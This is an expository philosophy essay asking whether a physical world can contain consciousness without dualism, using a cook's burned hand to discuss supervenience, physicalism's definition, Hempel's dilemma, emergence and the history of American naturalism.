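# Naturalism, materialism and emergence: can a physical world contain consciousness without dualism?

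## The question and the concepts it needs

The mind-body problem is the problem of how minds, and conscious experience in particular, relate to bodies and brains. Materialism, which most philosophers now call physicalism, is the view that everything is either physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts. Dualism is the view that the mental and the physical are fundamentally different. Naturalism is a weaker view than materialism. It holds that reality is one natural order, with nothing supernatural in it, and is open in principle to scientific inquiry. Some naturalists think that experience belongs to this order but is not identical with any physical property. They often appeal to emergence, the idea that a complex system can have features that depend on its parts but differ from any feature of those parts. According to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism*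 (2003), 51 per cent of the professional philosophers who answered a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards materialism about consciousness, against 22 per cent for dualism.

### A burned hand

A cook touches a hot stove. The heat damages her skin, nerve cells fire, her arm jerks back, and she feels pain.

Physiologists can explain a good deal of this. Nociceptors, which are sensory neurons that respond to actual or threatened tissue damage, turn the heat into electrical signals. The signals go to the spinal cord, where a network of cells processes them, and several pathways carry the result up to the brain (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025, *Pain Perception and Modulation*). *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* gives speeds of about 15 metres per second for the fast fibres and about 1 for the slow ones. Over a metre of arm, the fast signal takes about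 a fifteenth of a second and the slow one about a second, so the cook feels a prick and then, a moment later, a burn.

Pain and the withdrawal reflex can occur separately. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023) aimed brief laser heat pulses at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 people without. They recorded muscle activity and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 100 after each pulse. At least 70 per cent of the injured participants showed reflexes. Six of the fifteen had complete injuries, and none of those six felt pain. The nine with partial injuries make up only 60 per cent of the group, so some of the people who showed reflexes must have felt no pain. The uninjured participants rated the pulses at about 15 on average, yet only 28 per cent showed a reflex.

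Pain does not need signals from damaged tissue either. People who have lost a limb sometimes feel pain in it, which van Strien and Hollmann give as a case of pain without nociception, the nervous system's signalling of danger. But none of these cases separates the hurt from the brain. In a complete spinal injury, the signal presumably never reaches the brain. Van Strien and Hollmann also find no brain region that deals only with pain, and instead link pain to widespread activity that varies from one experience to the next. If the cook's hurt is something physical, the obvious candidate is that activity, which this report calls the firing.

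What is the hurt, and how does it fit into the world that physics describes? A complete physical record of the cook's brain would list every particle and every change of voltage, so it would include the firing. It is much less obvious whether the record would include the hurt.

"Hurt" here refers to a conscious experience, meaning what a state is like for the one who has it. The phrase "what it is like" comes from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), where he held that an organism has conscious mental states just when there is something it is like to be that organism. He clarified that asking what a burn is like means asking how it is "for the subject himself", not what it resembles, such as a bee sting. Many philosophers also define pain by its causal role, as the state that injury causes and that makes people cry out and look for help. Nagel did not deny that pain has this role,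 but he denied that describing the role gives a complete account of pain. The question about the cook concerns whatever such a description might leave out.

### Things, features, kinds and instances

The cook is a thing, and weighing sixty kilos, having a blistered palm and hurting are features of her. Philosophers call the thing a substance and its features properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dualism distinguishes two traditional senses of "substance": something that can exist by itself, and something unitary that persists through time. Properties can't exist by themselves, since there is no weight without something that weighs.

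Substance dualists hold that minds are non-physical things. On Descartes's version, the hot plate injures the cook's body, the body affects her mind, and her mind feels the pain. Her mind could in principle exist without any body. Martine Nida-Rümelin defends a weaker view in this family. She holds that the subject of experience is unitary and non-physical, but does not claim that it could exist on its own.

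Property dualists need no such extra thing. They hold that a physical thing, such as the cook or her brain, has some non-physical properties, and that hurting is one of them. The label is also used for a weaker claim, that no term of physics or chemistry could replace the word "pain". The same is true of "hurricane", because hurricanes differ in their physical make-up and people pick them out by what they do, yet nobody concludes that hurricanes have non-physical properties. A materialist can therefore accept the weaker claim. The encyclopedia entry calls it predicate dualism to distinguish it from property dualism, which is a claim about what the world contains.

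The sentence "the hurt is the firing" has two meanings, depending on whether it is about types or tokens, the individual instances of a type. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving his daughter a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. The same distinction applies to pains. "Pain is common after surgery" is about the type, since a single pain can't be common. The cook's hurt on a particular evening is a token.

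So the sentence may mean that this evening's hurt is the same event as this evening's firing. Or it may mean that hurting in this way, as a type, is having a certain type of brain activity. The claim about types is much stronger, because it implies that nothing could hurt as the cook does without sharing the relevant physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) illustrates this difficulty with the thought of the square root of two, which other life forms or intelligent androids might have without anything like a human brain. Similarly, if an animal with a very different nervous system can hurt just as the cook does, that type of hurt is not a type of human firing, even if every single hurt is a physical event.

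### Supervenience

Even people who deny that the pain is the firing usually agree that it depends on the firing. The standard term for this kind of dependence is supervenience. A supervenes on B if, in the slogan that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference. In the entry's example, a forger copies an El Greco painting down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so colour and shape supervene on the arrangement of molecules. Price and authorship do not, because the copy may have a different price and is not by El Greco. If pain supervenes on the physical, an exact physical duplicate of the cook, hot plate included, is also in pain.

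Jaegwon Kim gave the idea its best-known formal version in 1984, under the name "strong" supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* has his wording, which in symbols comes to this:

□ ∀x ∀F∈A [ Fx → ∃G∈B ( Gx ∧ □ ∀y ( Gy → Fy ) ) ]

Here □ means "necessarily", ∀ "for every" and ∃ "there is". Let A be the family of experiential properties, B the family of physical ones, F hurting, and x the cook. The formula then requires that if she hurts, she has some physical property G, presumably a pattern of firing, and that nothing could have G without hurting. The cook and an animal can hurt in virtue of different physical properties, so strong supervenience does not require types of experience to be identical to physical types.

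The inner □ matters most. Without it, the claim is only "weak" supervenience, which compares physical twins within a single possible world, that is, within one complete way things could have been. A world could match ours in every physical respect and yet contain no experience, so that burns never hurt anybody. Weak supervenience would hold in that world, because physical twins there would never differ in experience. It therefore cannot express the thought that the firing guarantees the pain. Strong supervenience compares individuals across worlds, so it is false if this painless copy of our world is among the worlds that count as possible.

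Saying that the hurt supervenes on the firing describes a pattern without explaining why it holds. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, points out that the area of a circle and the length of its radius supervene on each other, although they cannot each fix the other. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because the sum could never be different.

### Two kinds of necessity

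Which worlds count as possible depends on the kind of necessity in question. A truth is nomologically necessary if it could not be otherwise given the actual laws of nature, and metaphysically necessary if it could not have been otherwise under any laws. For example, two perfect spheres with the same volume must have the same surface area, whatever the laws. By contrast, the Wiedemann-Franz law says that, at a given temperature, metals that conduct electricity better also conduct heat better. Most philosophers would say that this relationship might not have held under different laws.

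Philosophers disagree about whether the cook's case is like the spheres or like the metals. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker claim that, as the laws of nature stand, there is no mental difference without a physical one. Even a follower of Descartes can accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supervenience. A being physically just like the cook but with no experience, which philosophers call a zombie, would break those laws. The dispute is about whether a zombie could have existed under other laws.

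Saul Kripke's image of God creating the world illustrates the difference between metaphysical and nomological necessity. Suppose God has placed every particle and laid down every law of physics. If the link between the cook's neural firing and her pain is metaphysically necessary, she is already in pain, and not even God could have made her brain as it is without the pain. If the link is only nomological, God must still add a law that whatever fires in this way hurts. Without that law, the cook would have the same firing and no pain.

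Measurement alone will not show which reading is right, because every cook anyone could scan lives under the actual laws, and both readings predict the same correlation between firing and reported pain. The readings differ about what the world contains. On the metaphysical reading, the hurt is arguably nothing over and above the physical facts, so weak emergentists, who want to remain physicalists, usually adopt it. Strong emergentists usually settle for the nomological reading and accept that the hurt is a further feature of the world.

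The contrast is somewhat less clear than it looks. Some philosophers hold that a property's place in the laws is essential to it, which would mean that many laws could not have been different. Others, including Jessica Wilson, doubt that the kind of necessity is enough to distinguish the two sorts of emergence.

### Causal closure

Whether the cook without pain would still snatch her hand away and run it under the tap depends on whether pain caused the cook who felt it to do so. People ordinarily assume that she turned on the tap because her hand hurt.

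Causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, challenges that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains it by tracing causes backwards. The cook's fingers turned the tap because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because motor nerves fired, and so on back through her brain to the hot plate. If closure is true, tracing this chain never requires mentioning anything non-physical. The thesis does not require determinism. If quantum events in her brain are a matter of chance, a version of closure still applies, on which prior physical circumstances fix the chances. Defenders of closure rely mainly on the record of physics and physiology, while strong emergentists generally reject it.

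Closure guarantees only that the turning of the tap has a sufficient physical cause. The hurt could still be that cause, or a second one alongside it. Some philosophers use a stronger principle, that no physical event has a non-physical cause. Others keep the weaker version and add that actions do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes, which is the starting point of the exclusion argument.

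### The question

The cook's hurt seems to be real and to depend on her brain. Yet hurting, as a type, does not seem to be the same property as any that a physicist or physiologist would list. Substance dualists can accept all of this, because they think a non-physical mind does the hurting. The question is whether experience can be real, dependent on the brain and not identical with anything physical, without a non-physical thing to have it.

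Non-reductive naturalists think a physical world can contain consciousness without dualism, and that the cook who feels the pain is a living organism made of ordinary matter. They disagree about how the neural firing is connected to her pain. The physicalists among them think the connection would hold under any laws of nature, so they must explain why the firing could not occur without the pain if the two properties are distinct. Strong emergentists think the connection depends on a law of nature beyond those of physics. They must show that the pain can affect what the cook does, and that their view is not just dualism without a soul.

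## What materialism claims, and what "physical" means

Non-reductive physicalists want to remain materialists, while strong emergentists usually do not, so the difference between them depends on what materialism claims. The oldest version of materialism was a claim about matter, but developments in physics forced materialists to replace it.

### From matter to the physical

Democritus supposedly held that only atoms and the void exist, and Hobbes and Gassendi revived a similar view in the seventeenth century. According to Wilson's *On Characterizing the Physical* (2005), materialists thought of material things as extended in space, impenetrable, conserved, and able to interact only deterministically.

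Physics did not support this view. Newton added forces such as gravity, which act between bodies but are not bodies. Nineteenth-century physicists added electric and magnetic fields, which spread through space without excluding other things. Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent, and later physicists found that an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate each other and leave only radiation. The claim that everything is matter in the old sense therefore conflicts with the existence of fields, such as the magnetic field that turns a compass needle.

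Most materialists kept the spirit of the view and let physicists find out what the basic things are. This made materialism depend on experiments in a way it had not for Hobbes, who could hope to know what matter was by thinking about it.

According to Daniel Stoljar's *Physicalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s. Philosophers often attribute to them the claim that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement, so "the cook is in pain" would have to mean something about her body or behaviour. Physicalists today make a claim about the world rather than about language, which is why many philosophers now treat "physicalism" and "materialism" as synonyms.

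### A duplicate of the world

Physicalists accept that law courts and toothaches exist. They hold that everything supervenes on the physical, as the colours of the El Greco painting supervene on its molecules.

Frank Jackson turned this idea into a definition in 1998. Physicalism is true of our world if and only if every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in all respects. With @ for our world, the condition is:

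∀w [ w is a minimal physical duplicate of @ → w is a duplicate of @ in all respects ]

A minimal physical duplicate of our world matches it in every physical respect, laws included, and contains nothing more than it must to match. Suppose our world has no ghosts, but some other possible world is physically just like ours and also has non-physical ghosts that never affect anything. That world differs from ours even though it is a physical duplicate. The mere possibility of such a world should not make physicalism false of ours, so Jackson excludes it by requiring the duplicate to be minimal.

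The painless physical copy of our world is still one of the worlds to compare with ours, because it leaves something out and adds nothing. A physicalist therefore has to hold that this copy is impossible under any laws of nature.

Most philosophers accept that physicalism implies this much, but many doubt that it is enough. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in natural terms. He also came to hold that two things with the same intrinsic nature must be equally good. If a kind act is wholly physical, then a minimal physical duplicate of our world would contain the same act, and it would be just as good. A follower of Moore can therefore agree that goodness passes Jackson's test and still deny that it is a physical property.

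Someone could take the same view of pain, holding that the hurt is distinct from the firing but that the firing would necessitate the hurt under any possible laws. Stoljar calls this position necessitation dualism. It satisfies Jackson's definition but is still a form of dualism.

Some physicalists reply that the position makes no sense, because it violates Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. But the dictum is controversial, and Moore's view of goodness does not look like a contradiction. Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates is also evidence against the dictum. The set exists in every world in which Socrates does, but a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. Most philosophers in the debate have conceded that supervenience alone is too weak to define physicalism.

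The necessitation dualist posits an unexplained connection between the firing and the hurt that is not part of physics. Terence Horgan proposed in 1993 that physicalists should rule out such connections. *Physicalism, Scientific Respectability, and Strongly Emergent Properties* (Symons 2015) quotes a passage in which he holds that any "unexplained explainers" must be facts or laws within physics. On his proposal, a physicalist must be able to explain, from physics alone, why the hurt comes with the firing.

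### Identity and realisation

The simplest explanation is that the hurt and the firing are one property, so nobody has to explain why they always occur together. This is the identity theory, which U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart defended in the late 1950s. It is the standard form of reductive physicalism because it identifies types of experience with types of physical process. Place compared it to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. "Lightning" and "electrical discharge" refer to the same thing, even though they differ in meaning and people talked about lightning for centuries without knowing anything about electricity.

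In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), Feigl objected to treating pain and nerve firing as two things joined by a law. He called such laws "nomological danglers". They would connect events that any observer can check with events that other people cannot independently check. They would also be useless as premises in any future physics or biology, because everything publicly observable could be derived without them. Feigl admitted that the identity theory rests partly on scientific assumptions, which only the future study of the brain could confirm.

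In a passage that *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties* reproduces, Smart considers the objection that even if a sensation is a brain process, the process may have "emergent" properties that are irreducibly non-physical. The cook's pain might be the firing of her neurons, yet that firing might have a painful quality that no physiologist's description includes, which would be property dualism again.

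Smart's solution was to describe experiences in words that are neutral between the physical and the non-physical. When the cook reports a burning pain, she means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when something burns her. Her report doesn't specify what this is, so it could be a brain process. Smart came to doubt the theory and gave it up for a time in the 1960s, then returned to it and blamed the lapse on mental exhaustion. Critics think the neutral description succeeds only by omitting the painful quality, which is what needed explaining.

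A physicalist can fall back on the claim about tokens, but it is too weak to define physicalism, since a property dualist can agree that this evening's pain is an event in the cook's brain.

Type identity has the opposite fault of being too strong. Stoljar's example is the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which has legal power over lower courts. It is hard to believe that having this power is identical to any property a physicist could describe, yet the existence of courts doesn't count against physicalism. Philosophers have raised a similar doubt about pain, since creatures with very different bodies might share it.

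Non-reductive physicalists conclude that pain is a distinct property which physical properties realise. The standard comparison is with a computer, where a circuit realises a program by doing what the program requires. The program is not identical with the circuit, because other circuits could run it, but a working circuit needs nothing added to it to run the program. If pain is like this, no special law is needed for it to occur in the cook.

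Crane, in *Dualism, Monism, Physicalism*, argues that a physicalist must reduce the mind in at least one of two senses, by identifying mental phenomena with physical ones or by explaining them in physical terms. Someone who does neither can still deny that there are two kinds of thing in the world, but Crane sees little reason to call that view physicalism. Non-reductive physicalists reject the identity, so on his view they must explain mental phenomena in physical terms. Horgan's requirement has the same consequence. Engineers can explain the program by showing how the circuit carries out each step. The dispute over weak emergence is largely about whether anyone could explain the hurt in the same way.

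### Hempel's dilemma

All these versions of physicalism use the word "physical" as if its meaning were clear. Carl Hempel argued in 1969 that it is not. In the form that later philosophers have given it, his argument runs as follows:

1. Physicalists explain "physical" by pointing to physics. The basic physical things are the ones that physicists' theories describe.
2. The theories in question are either the present ones or those of some ideal, completed physics.
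3. Present physics is incomplete and partly wrong. If the basic physical things are the ones it describes, then some basic things are almost certainly not physical, and physicalism is false.
4. Nobody knows what an ideal physics would describe, and it might even include minds. If the physical is whatever such a physics describes, then physicalism excludes nothing and is empty.
5. Physicalism is therefore either false or empty.

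Andrew Melnyk accepts the first horn, which defines the physical by present physics. He concedes that physicalism is then probably false, but denies that this is a reason to give it up. Scientists often favour a hypothesis because it is more likely than its rivals, even when it is unlikely to be true, just as the favourite in a race with twenty runners can be the best bet and still probably lose. For Melnyk, a rival must be a theory that somebody has formulated to explain many of the same things. The bare denial of physicalism explains nothing, so it does not count. Physicalists need only think that their view is more probable than dualism and its other real competitors.

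Wilson objects that present physics has zero probability of being true. The Standard Model, which covers the electromagnetic and nuclear forces, is inconsistent with general relativity, which covers gravity. They cannot both be true, and a theory with probability zero cannot be more likely than its rivals. Physicalists could say instead that present physics is close to the truth. But they would then have to explain what that means, and the natural way to do so is by comparison with a completed physics, which brings back the second horn of the dilemma.

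The conflict between these two theories matters in extreme conditions, such as the centre of a black hole, and hardly at all in a brain. A physicalist who cares mainly about minds might therefore be content with the part of physics that applies to nerve cells. But this answer does not meet Stoljar's second objection. Medieval physicists thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because it has a property called impetus. They were wrong, but impetus would have been a physical property if it had existed, and a world containing it could have been wholly physical. Whether a property is physical therefore can't depend on whether present physics includes it.

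In their 1990 paper *There Is No Question of Physicalism*, Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor argue for the more radical conclusion that no one has defined physicalism in a way that makes it worth debating. In *Reply to Pettit*, Crane argues that "physical" has either a very restrictive sense, which makes physicalism clearly false, or a broad one, which makes it nearly empty. Stoljar thinks this is too much to ask of a definition, because people understand many words that they cannot analyse, and the failure of one style of definition does not show that there is no concept to define.

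A thought experiment by Colin McGinn supports Stoljar here. In *What is Physicalism?*, McGinn imagines that physicists add a theory of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, to their account of the basic features of matter, and that its inventor wins the Nobel Prize in Physics. He asks whether this would vindicate physicalism. If "physical" meant only "whatever physicists study", the answer would obviously be yes. Yet Barry Loewer, who is sympathetic to physicalism, holds that a theory with basic experiential properties would not be a physical theory. People who hesitate to say yes evidently have some further idea of what "physical" means.

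Wilson thinks this is the real lesson of the second horn. She denies that defining the physical by ideal physics would make physicalism empty. Physics deals only with the most basic things, so it would still be a substantial question whether brains and their pains are anything over and above those things. Her concern is that ideal physics might include conscious particles, which would make physicalism true in a case where it ought to be false. She therefore counts something as physical if present or ideal physics treats it at least approximately accurately, with the added condition that it is not fundamentally mental.

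Under this definition, a physicalist can accept that the cook's pain is mental, provided that it is nothing over and above things that are not mental. But physicalists must deny that mentality is a basic feature of anything, whether of electrons, as panpsychists believe, or of whole brains, as strong emergentists believe.

Barbara Montero thinks the extra condition makes the reference to physics unnecessary. She has suggested dropping the word "physical" and asking directly whether the mental is fundamental. She also finds it odd to let scientists settle every question about what exists except this one. If philosophers may exclude basic minds in advance, she asks, why not basic moral or aesthetic properties too? Wilson replies that moral and aesthetic properties require minds, so her one condition already covers them. She keeps the reference to physics because it gives some idea of which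 basic things physicalists have in mind. Another reason to keep it is that if "physical" meant simply "not mental", a vital force present only in living things would count as physical, and almost nobody thinks it should.

Janice Dowell, by contrast, defines the physical by the kind of theory physics is, one that explains and predicts the behaviour of the world's most basic elements through a unified set of laws. Such a theory could not include miraculous powers, but it might include basic experiences if they obeyed laws. Dowell accepts this, and thinks conscious quarks seem incompatible with physicalism only because it is so hard to believe that physicists would discover them. Wilson answers that we need the concept of the physical mainly to state the mind-body problem, and that a definition on which basic minds could be physical does not help with that. Wilson's definition is better for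 asking whether strong emergentism is a rival to physicalism, since on Dowell's a strong emergentist might turn out to be a physicalist.

### Two senses of "physical"

The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already separated two meanings of the word in the 1950s. Their paper appeared in Feigl and Scriven (1956), in *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis*, a collection whose editors describe emergence as the idea that physical systems of a certain complexity acquire properties of an essentially new kind. Meehl and Sellars (1956), in *The Concept of Emergence*, defined the two senses in this way:

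- An event or entity is physical-1 if it "belongs in the space-time network".
- An event or entity is physical-2 if one can define it using only the basic theoretical terms that suffice for a complete description of the universe's actual states before life appeared. These terms need not cover the universe's "potentialities".

The temperature of the hot plate is physical in both senses. It has a place and a time, and physicists can define it through the motion of particles, which existed long before life. The cook's hurt also has a time, and arguably a place, since it occurs in her when she touches the plate. If it belongs in the network of events in space and time, it is physical-1. But if mass, charge and the other terms needed to describe a lifeless universe are not enough to define hurting, her hurt is not physical-2. Meehl and Sellars's emergentist believes this about "raw feels", their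 term for experiences such as the hurt.

They also warned against a tempting inference. Let q and r be two physical-2 quantities, such as the rate of firing and the number of cells involved, and let a be the strength of the hurt. Suppose that a law fixes the hurt:

a = g(q, r)

We can then replace a with g(q, r) in any formula, so a scientist could calculate everything the cook does without using a term for pain. This does not show that the pain is physical-2, because the substitution requires only a law connecting a to q and r, and that law could hold even if the pain were something new. Meehl and Sellars made this point in reply to Stephen Pepper, who had argued that emergent qualities could have no effects. They regarded the existence of such qualities as an empirical question.

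Someone who holds that the hurt is emergent in this way can therefore claim to be a materialist in the first sense, since they take the hurt to be an event in the natural world and not something that a soul outside space has. They are not a materialist in the second sense. *Physicalism, the Identity Theory, and the Doctrine of Emergence* shows how broad the first use can be. Its abstract distinguishes two kinds of "physicalism". On the first kind, raw feels do not fit into a purely physical framework, which the article interprets as the claim that they are emergent. Most physicalists today would call that view a rival to their own.

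Feigl also used the labels "physical-1" and "physical-2", but not in quite the same senses as Meehl and Sellars. His "physical-1" applies to terms that are logically connected with what different observers can check. The cook's hurt easily passes Meehl and Sellars's test for "physical-1", but Feigl thought that whether experience passes his was perhaps the central puzzle about mind and body. His "physical-2" is closer to theirs, since it covers the concepts that suffice to explain lifeless nature. He guessed that science would eventually explain living things and minds with the same concepts, and he called this guess bold and risky.

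Meehl and Sellars's second sense of "physical" also handles Hempel's dilemma fairly well. It does not depend on present physics, so gaps in today's theories do not make physicalism false. It also does not count everything physicists may one day study as physical. Julie's theory of qualia would count only if it were needed to describe the universe before life. Impetus would have been physical-2 in a world where it existed, but a vital force would not. Panpsychism remains a difficulty. If electrons had experiences before there was life, a complete description of the universe at that time would have to mention those experiences, and experience might then be physical-2. Wilson's condition would still be necessary to exclude that case.

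The word "define" causes a second difficulty. Non-reductive physicalists doubt that anyone could define pain in the vocabulary of physics, just as nobody could define a court's legal power that way. Taken strictly, the second sense would therefore exclude their view along with strong emergentism. They can avoid this by requiring only that every property be either physical-2 or realised by physical-2 properties. This would allow a pain that the firing realises, even if no physicist could define it, but exclude a pain that needed a further basic law to connect it with the firing.

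## What naturalism claims, and how it parted from materialism

Philosophers disagree about how to define physicalism, but they roughly agree on what it is meant to exclude. Naturalism is vaguer. David Papineau writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism that the term "has no very precise meaning in contemporary philosophy". He thinks this is because most philosophers regard "naturalist" as a term of praise, so those with weak naturalist commitments define it loosely enough to qualify, while those with stronger commitments define it more strictly. He considers it fruitless to look for an official definition.

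Philosophers who think the cook's hurt is not a physical property usually want to add that it is still natural. How informative this is depends on what "natural" excludes.

### What exists and how to find out

Naturalism is usually defined as the view that reality is one natural order and open to scientific inquiry. This definition combines two claims. According to ontological naturalism, there are no gods, immaterial souls or other supernatural things. According to methodological naturalism, the methods of the sciences have some kind of general authority in finding out what exists.

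Verhaegh points out in *Nagel's Philosophical Development* that each claim seems compatible with denying the other. Someone might think that the natural world is all there is, but that people learn about parts of it by non-scientific means. Someone else might trust only scientific methods and still suppose that the whole world depends on a god those methods cannot detect.

"Methodological naturalism" also has two meanings. Philosophers of religion often use it for the view that religious commitments have no place within scientific work, which a devout chemist can accept. Papineau uses it for the view that philosophers and scientists are engaged in the same enterprise. Both want knowledge of the natural world that goes beyond the meanings of words, and both must get it from experience. On this view, the best overall theory should settle whether the cook's pain is the firing in her brain, as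 it should any other question about the world.

Papineau concedes that more observations rarely settle philosophical questions, because philosophers typically have all the data they could want and are unsure how to accommodate them. No brain scan can settle the cook's case, for example. Critics of methodological naturalism add that philosophers test their theories against intuitions about imaginary cases, such as zombies, rather than observations. Its defenders can reply that these intuitions matter less than they seem to, or that they rest on experience.

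Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University (not Thomas Nagel, who wrote "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"), denied that the two claims can be separated. He argued that what people count as "nature" has changed as science has progressed, so nobody can explain what it means to call the natural world self-sufficient without relying on the best current theories and the methods that produced them. Naturalists had rarely agreed about the basic principles of things, but he wrote in 1935 that they shared a way of supporting their views.

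### Sellars and his labels

Roy Wood Sellars (1880–1973) taught philosophy at the University of Michigan and was the father of Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote with Meehl on emergence. In *Evolutionary Naturalism* (1922), the elder Sellars remarked that everyone was now a naturalist, but that this common naturalism was so vague that it indicated a direction more than a belief. His own version was more specific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roy Wood Sellars*, he held that under favourable conditions life emerges from matter and mind from life, and that each level has new wholes with causal powers of their own, which can affect their parts. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, in an appendix also titled *Evolutionary Naturalism*, quotes him on scientists' recent "admission of creative synthesis in nature".

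Sellars insisted that nothing enters nature from outside when this happens. During a year in Europe he had discussed evolution with Henri Bergson, who explained it by a vital impetus, and had studied with Hans Driesch, a biologist who believed in a special principle of life. Sellars wanted to keep their idea that new things arise in nature without adding a force or principle to explain it.

His article *Why Naturalism and Not Materialism?* (1927) explains why he preferred the first label. It defines materialism as a theory about the stuff of reality, traditionally opposed to idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. Naturalism is the view that nature, meaning the system of things in space, time and causal relations, is the whole of reality, and its opposite is supernaturalism. The two theories answer different questions, so a person can accept naturalism without having decided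 what the basic stuff is.

The distinction had some practical use. Sellars drafted the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, which declares that nobody created the universe, that human beings emerged within nature, and that the traditional dualism of mind and body is mistaken. The signatories, who included John Dewey, the best-known American philosopher of the time, did not have to agree about matter to accept these claims.

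By 1932 Sellars was also calling himself a physicalist, though in a sense of his own that included emergence. In *Is Naturalism Enough?* (1944), he concluded that naturalism was not enough. Dewey and his followers had claimed the word, and Sellars thought their version committed them to too little about what exists. Dewey's former student Sidney Hook replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, questioning whether Sellars's physical realism was sufficient. In *Toward a Naturalistic Philosophy of Experience*, Marvin Farber, who edited an anthology with Sellars in 1949, wrote that people had used "materialism" in an uncompromising way but associated "naturalism" with agnosticism and a spirit of compromise. He added that this usage gives only a general direction, and that a philosopher still has to spell out the position.

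Sellars then spoke of a "new materialism", and in *Panpsychism or Evolutionary Materialism* (1959) of an evolutionary one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his basic views changed little over his career. That seems right about the emergent levels, which he defended under every label. His choice of label reflected whom he was arguing against. In the 1920s he wanted to distance himself from the old materialists, who he thought left no room for life, mind and value. By the 1940s his opponents included naturalists who would not commit to a view of what the world consists of.

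It is harder to decide whether his mature view was materialism in today's sense. He held an early version of the identity theory, on which the cook knows a brain event by having it and a physiologist knows the same event by observing it. In 1959 he noted that Place and Smart had revived an idea he had published in 1922, when people told him he was going too far. But he also held that higher-level things act on their parts in ways that don't reduce to the action of the parts. Hatfield (2015), in *Radical Empiricism, Critical Realism, and American Functionalism*, describes him as a realist about the physical world who was neither a mechanist nor a reductionist. Sellars was a materialist about substances, since he thought only material systems exist. But if the powers of those systems really are new, most physicalists today would not count him as a physicalist.

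The same disagreement arose again decades later, in a debate in the journal *Neuroscience* between 1977 and 1982. The philosopher Mario Bunge and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry both called themselves emergentists but disagreed about whether to link emergentism with materialism (Blitz, *Evolution, Emergence and Mind*, 1985).

### Are naturalists materialists?

Bertrand Russell began *Non-Materialistic Naturalism* (1942) by observing that materialism had been uncommon among professional philosophers since Plato and Aristotle became authoritative. His own naturalism was not materialist, because since 1921 he had held that minds and material objects are both constructed from events that are neither mental nor material. On this view, no soul is needed to explain the cook's pain, but matter is no more basic than mind. Sellars did not think a materialist could accept this, because he held that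 materialists must first be realists about the things people perceive.

Dewey refused the materialist label for a different reason. Critics were blaming naturalism for the evils of the war years, and some claimed that materialists could defend democracy only by being inconsistent. In *Anti-Naturalism in Extremis*, Dewey (1943) noted that religious critics and believers in a higher faculty of Reason both identified naturalism with materialism, then accused naturalists of reducing everything distinctively human to something lower. He replied that nothing in naturalism requires reducing human traits to those of worms, clams, cats or monkeys.

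Dewey also argued, in Partisan Review (1943), that the word "materialism" no longer fitted naturalists. Greek and medieval philosophers thought of matter as base and inert and opposed it to everything higher, but matter in modern science has none of these low properties. "Materialism" also acquired its meaning by contrast with "spiritualism", and naturalists have no place for spirit.

The point about modern matter is fair and removes much of the insult, but the point about contrast is weaker. "Mortal" gets its meaning partly by contrast with "immortal", but people would still be mortal if there were no immortals. Likewise, a philosopher who thinks everything is physical holds a definite view, whether or not anybody still believes in spirits.

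In a 1945 review of *Naturalism and the Human Spirit*, an anthology published the year before, the Yale philosopher W. H. Sheldon argued that naturalism was just materialism. Swift had already claimed in *Naturalizing The Supernatural* that the two were different names for one popular outlook, but Sheldon gave an argument. Naturalists accept only the scientific method as a source of reliable knowledge of nature. That method, he claimed, cannot give knowledge of anything mental or spiritual. "Nature" must therefore mean physical nature for the naturalist, and naturalism is "materialism pure and simple". He concluded that naturalists could not settle the old conflict between materialism and idealism, as they had hoped, because they had already sided with materialism.

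Dewey, Hook and Nagel replied to him within the year in *Are Naturalists Materialists?* (1945). All three had written for the anthology, according to *Introduction à Dewey, Hook et Nagel « Les naturalistes sont-ils matérialistes ? »* (2018). Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, judged from the style of the argument that Nagel wrote most of the reply.

They rejected Sheldon's premise about method. Scientists can know about a thing without observing it directly, as long as their claims have consequences that other people can check. A doctor can find out whether the cook is in pain from what she says and does and from the state of her hand, without feeling the pain himself, because knowing that somebody has an experience is different from having it.

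They then separated two things that "materialism" might mean:

- Pains, emotions and experiences of beauty occur only where there are suitably organised bodies. Dewey, Hook and Nagel accepted this, and did not mind if Sheldon called it materialism.
- Mental things are "nothing but" physical things, so that a statement about a pain means the same as some statement in physical terms. They rejected this, and thought that a naturalist had no reason to believe it.

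The reply succeeds against Sheldon's argument, because scientific method does not imply that only physical things exist, and a naturalist who uses it can study the cook's pain as a pain. The reply also shows that the three authors did not hold the thesis about meaning that philosophers attribute to Neurath and Carnap.

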